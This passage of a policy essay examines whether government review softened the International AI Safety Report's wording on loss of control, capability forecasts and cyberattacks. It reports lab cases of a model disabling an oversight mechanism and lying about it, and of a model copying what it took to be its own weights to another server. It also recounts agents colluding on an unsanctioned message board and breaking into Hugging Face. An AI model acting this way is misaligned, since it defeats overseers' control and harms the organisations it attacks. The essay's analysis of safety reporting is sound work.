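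In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) is milder on this point and mentions only "malicious actors such as criminals". In an interview for the launch, Bengio cited the misuse of Claude Code as an example of safeguards falling behind, and Transformer described the attackers as allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group. It isn't clear whether Bengio or the journalist mentioned China. The press release is the most cautious of the three documents and came from the Chair's own office, so a comment from the panel on the Report's draft is unlikely to explain its wording.

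Another omission fits the filtering explanation better. Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power against opponents. The 2026 edition has no section on this subject, although he had the final say on its scope. It comes closest in a sentence noting that AI systems which help governments analyse vast amounts of data could also enable "surveillance and social control", and in a box on how a small group might secretly tamper with a powerful model. Every government has some reason to want the subject left out. But the omission doesn't prove filtering, because evidence is also hard to collect on something that its perpetrators try to hide.

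### From "likely" to "plausible"

Loss of control and the pace of progress suit the test of vagueness because all three longer reports cover them. The wording below comes mainly from the reports' summaries and lists of key points.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could current systems cause a loss of control? | No, by broad consensus; the risk "appears negligible" | No, by broad consensus | No, but they show "early signs" of relevant capabilities |
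| What do experts think of future loss of control? | Some find it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to consider | Some find it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention | Some find it implausible, and others likely enough to "merit attention" |
| How fast will capabilities improve? | Some experts think a slowdown by far the most likely; others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely | Anywhere from slowly to extremely rapidly | Progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically |

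The text on current systems has become more worrying and more specific, so any government that wanted it to be vague did not succeed. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a laboratory test in which a model, told to pursue a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights. They also reported what models couldn't do, such as reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

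The change in the second row is more suspicious. In 2024, Bengio distinguished experts who considered loss of control likely from those who considered it unlikely but serious. By 2026, the two groups had been merged into one that considers it likely enough to merit attention, which would fit someone who puts the chance at 1%. An official who reads only the key points would no longer learn that some experts think loss of control will probably happen. The wording on severity became blunter, though, since the same key points mention that some experts take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously.

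The treatment of the pace of progress changed in a similar way. The interim report said that some experts expected a slowdown and others thought very rapid progress possible or likely. The 2026 summary calls all the outcomes plausible and attributes none of them to anyone. One possible reason is the use of the OECD's four scenarios, which describe what could happen but not how likely it is. The OECD is an intergovernmental body with its own nominee on the panel, and it helped frame a central question. Bengio announced the collaboration in his foreword.

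The chapter on capabilities is more specific than the executive summary. It includes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The executive summary had room for these figures, and they would have been more useful to a minister than a list of possible outcomes.

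The statements on cyberattacks also changed with the evidence. In May 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. Less than two years later, he and his colleagues described an intrusion that AI had mostly carried out. If governments are filtering the text, they haven't stopped it from becoming more alarming.

### Looking for softer wording after review

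The Key Updates of late 2025 seem a natural comparison for the 2026 edition, since they cover some of the same research a few months earlier. They contain more precise statements. The November update reported that attacks on leading models' safeguards succeeded about half the time with ten attempts, while the executive summary of the 2026 edition states only that users can "still sometimes" obtain harmful outputs.

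However, the comparison can't show what effect government review had, because both updates state that the panel provided technical feedback. Nominees could comment on the sharper text as well as the milder one. Writers also routinely leave figures out of a summary to save space.

A better comparison is with the Chair's note on OpenAI's o3, which Bengio added to the January 2025 edition on his own. No published account mentions any panel review of it. If governments had been holding him back, the note should be bolder than the rest of the report. Bengio wrote that the trends behind o3 could have "profound implications" for AI risks, but also that there was no evidence yet about the model's real-world effects and no information that confirmed or ruled out major new risks. That is about as cautious as anything the whole team wrote. The simpler explanation is that he writes this way about new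 evidence, though he may have been careful because he knew governments would read the note too.

### Half an hour or several hours

In one example from programming, a reader could easily mistake a technical choice for political caution. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a human programmer about half an hour. In a press release published the same day, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said that AI can complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Someone comparing the two might suspect that officials had persuaded the writers to weaken their claim.

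Both statements match research by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, and estimated how long each took a skilled person. They then calculated the length of task at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks as short as 25 minutes. At four hours, the success rate fell below 25%.

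The half hour in the Report is therefore the figure for an 80% success rate, and the press release evidently used the figure for 50%. The capabilities chapter gives both, so nobody suppressed the higher number. The stricter measure suits the word "reliably" better, though the word is still generous for a system that fails one time in five. The Report adds that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

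The press release's claims about programming sound stronger than the Report's, while its claims about cyberattacks sound weaker. If government pressure explained these differences, they would probably all point in the same direction.

### Do careful scientists understate the danger?

Caution in climate science has a well-studied explanation that doesn't involve governments. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later outcomes. They found that scientists, including those who wrote the IPCC's volumes on physical science, had underestimated some important effects of warming and overestimated others less often. They suggested that scientific norms were partly responsible, because scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a mistaken claim does them more harm if it is dramatic.

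Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what was later observed, and 14 were after correcting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate, so the projections did not systematically understate warming. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist et al., 2025) found that a projection from the mid-1990s came within about a centimetre of the actual rise over 30 years, but underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about two centimetres. Understatement seems most common where scientists understand a process poorly, as is the case in much of AI safety.

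The events of 2026 allow a first check on the Report, because the February edition covers only research published before December 2025.

Cyberattacks are the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The 2026 edition had mentioned collusion between agents as a concern for which "empirical evidence remains limited".

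Neither statement was wrong when the writers made it, and the agents in July were probably more capable than any system the writers had been able to assess. The writers had also identified the right danger, but the text didn't convey how soon it might arrive. The unqualified statement that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control has held up better, but mainly because the July attack falls outside the edition's narrow definition of loss of control.

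The projections about programming were too low, and the writers had less excuse for them. They assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the average since 2019. METR had warned in its own 2025 paper that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months on the 80% measure. Going from half an hour to four hours takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the slower rate and about 13 at the faster one.

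METR's later measurements also suggest faster progress. With a seven-month doubling time, a system that managed two and a half hours in the second half of 2025 would have had a successor that managed about five by spring 2026. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the 50% measure. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR revised its set of tasks in January and doesn't consider results above 16 hours reliable.)

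The forecasts in mathematics were even less accurate. The 2026 edition cites experts who saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, made up of research-level problems.

The mathematics forecasts came from outside experts, and no government had an obvious reason to lower them. The choice of the seven-month average also seems to reflect researchers' habit of trusting a long data series more than a short one. Brysse and colleagues' explanation therefore fits these errors better than filtering by governments does.

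The Report's finding of no overall job losses but weaker demand for some early-career workers has held up so far. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Report's errors are mostly understatements of how fast capabilities would grow, and most of the other chapters depend on that pace in some way.

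### Too gloomy or too timid

Critics disagree about whether the Report's tone is too negative or too mild. Ireland's panel member found the interim report "excessively negative". Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread slowly, have good reason to think human extinction scenarios get too much space, but both stayed on for the 2026 edition. Dobbe's criticism implies that the Report is too mild, since he thinks tests of a model miss dangers that arise from how organisations use it.

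Bengio, the report's Chair, is the most prominent person who sounds more worried than the text. At the launch, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people couldn't be "in total denial" now that there was empirical evidence. The 2026 edition covers the same evidence but notes that models showed the behaviour behind these concerns in specific laboratory settings, and typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

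This gap between Bengio and the Report is encouraging if colleagues who disagreed with him persuaded him to accept milder wording. He would then have accepted the text as the group's position without fully sharing its emphasis, which is close to what Beatty and Moore recommend. The gap is less encouraging if he toned the text down to keep governments on the list. Since he had the final say in either case, readers can't tell from the published wording which happened.

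Complaints from both sides don't prove that the Report got the balance right, because a text can exaggerate one risk and understate another. The record since February suggests that critics who call the Report too timid have a stronger case about the pace of progress. Nobody has enough evidence to settle how likely extinction is.

### What the drafts would reveal

Only the unpublished record could explain the wording of two passages in the 2026 edition. The first is the sentence about the November 2025 hacking campaign, which doesn't name China. If an early draft named China and the reviewed version didn't, readers would want to know who asked for the change and why. If no draft ever named China, the panel's comments didn't cause the omission. The second passage no longer mentions the experts who consider loss of control likely. An editor may have merged two groups to shorten a sentence, or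 a reviewer may have objected. The American comments would be especially interesting, because the United States saw drafts and then refused to sign.

Publishing the drafts and comments still wouldn't reveal what writers never wrote because they expected an objection. To find out how common this is, someone independent of the Chair and the Secretariat would have to ask the writers, in confidence, whether they had left anything out because governments would read it. There are only 33 writers, so this would not take long.
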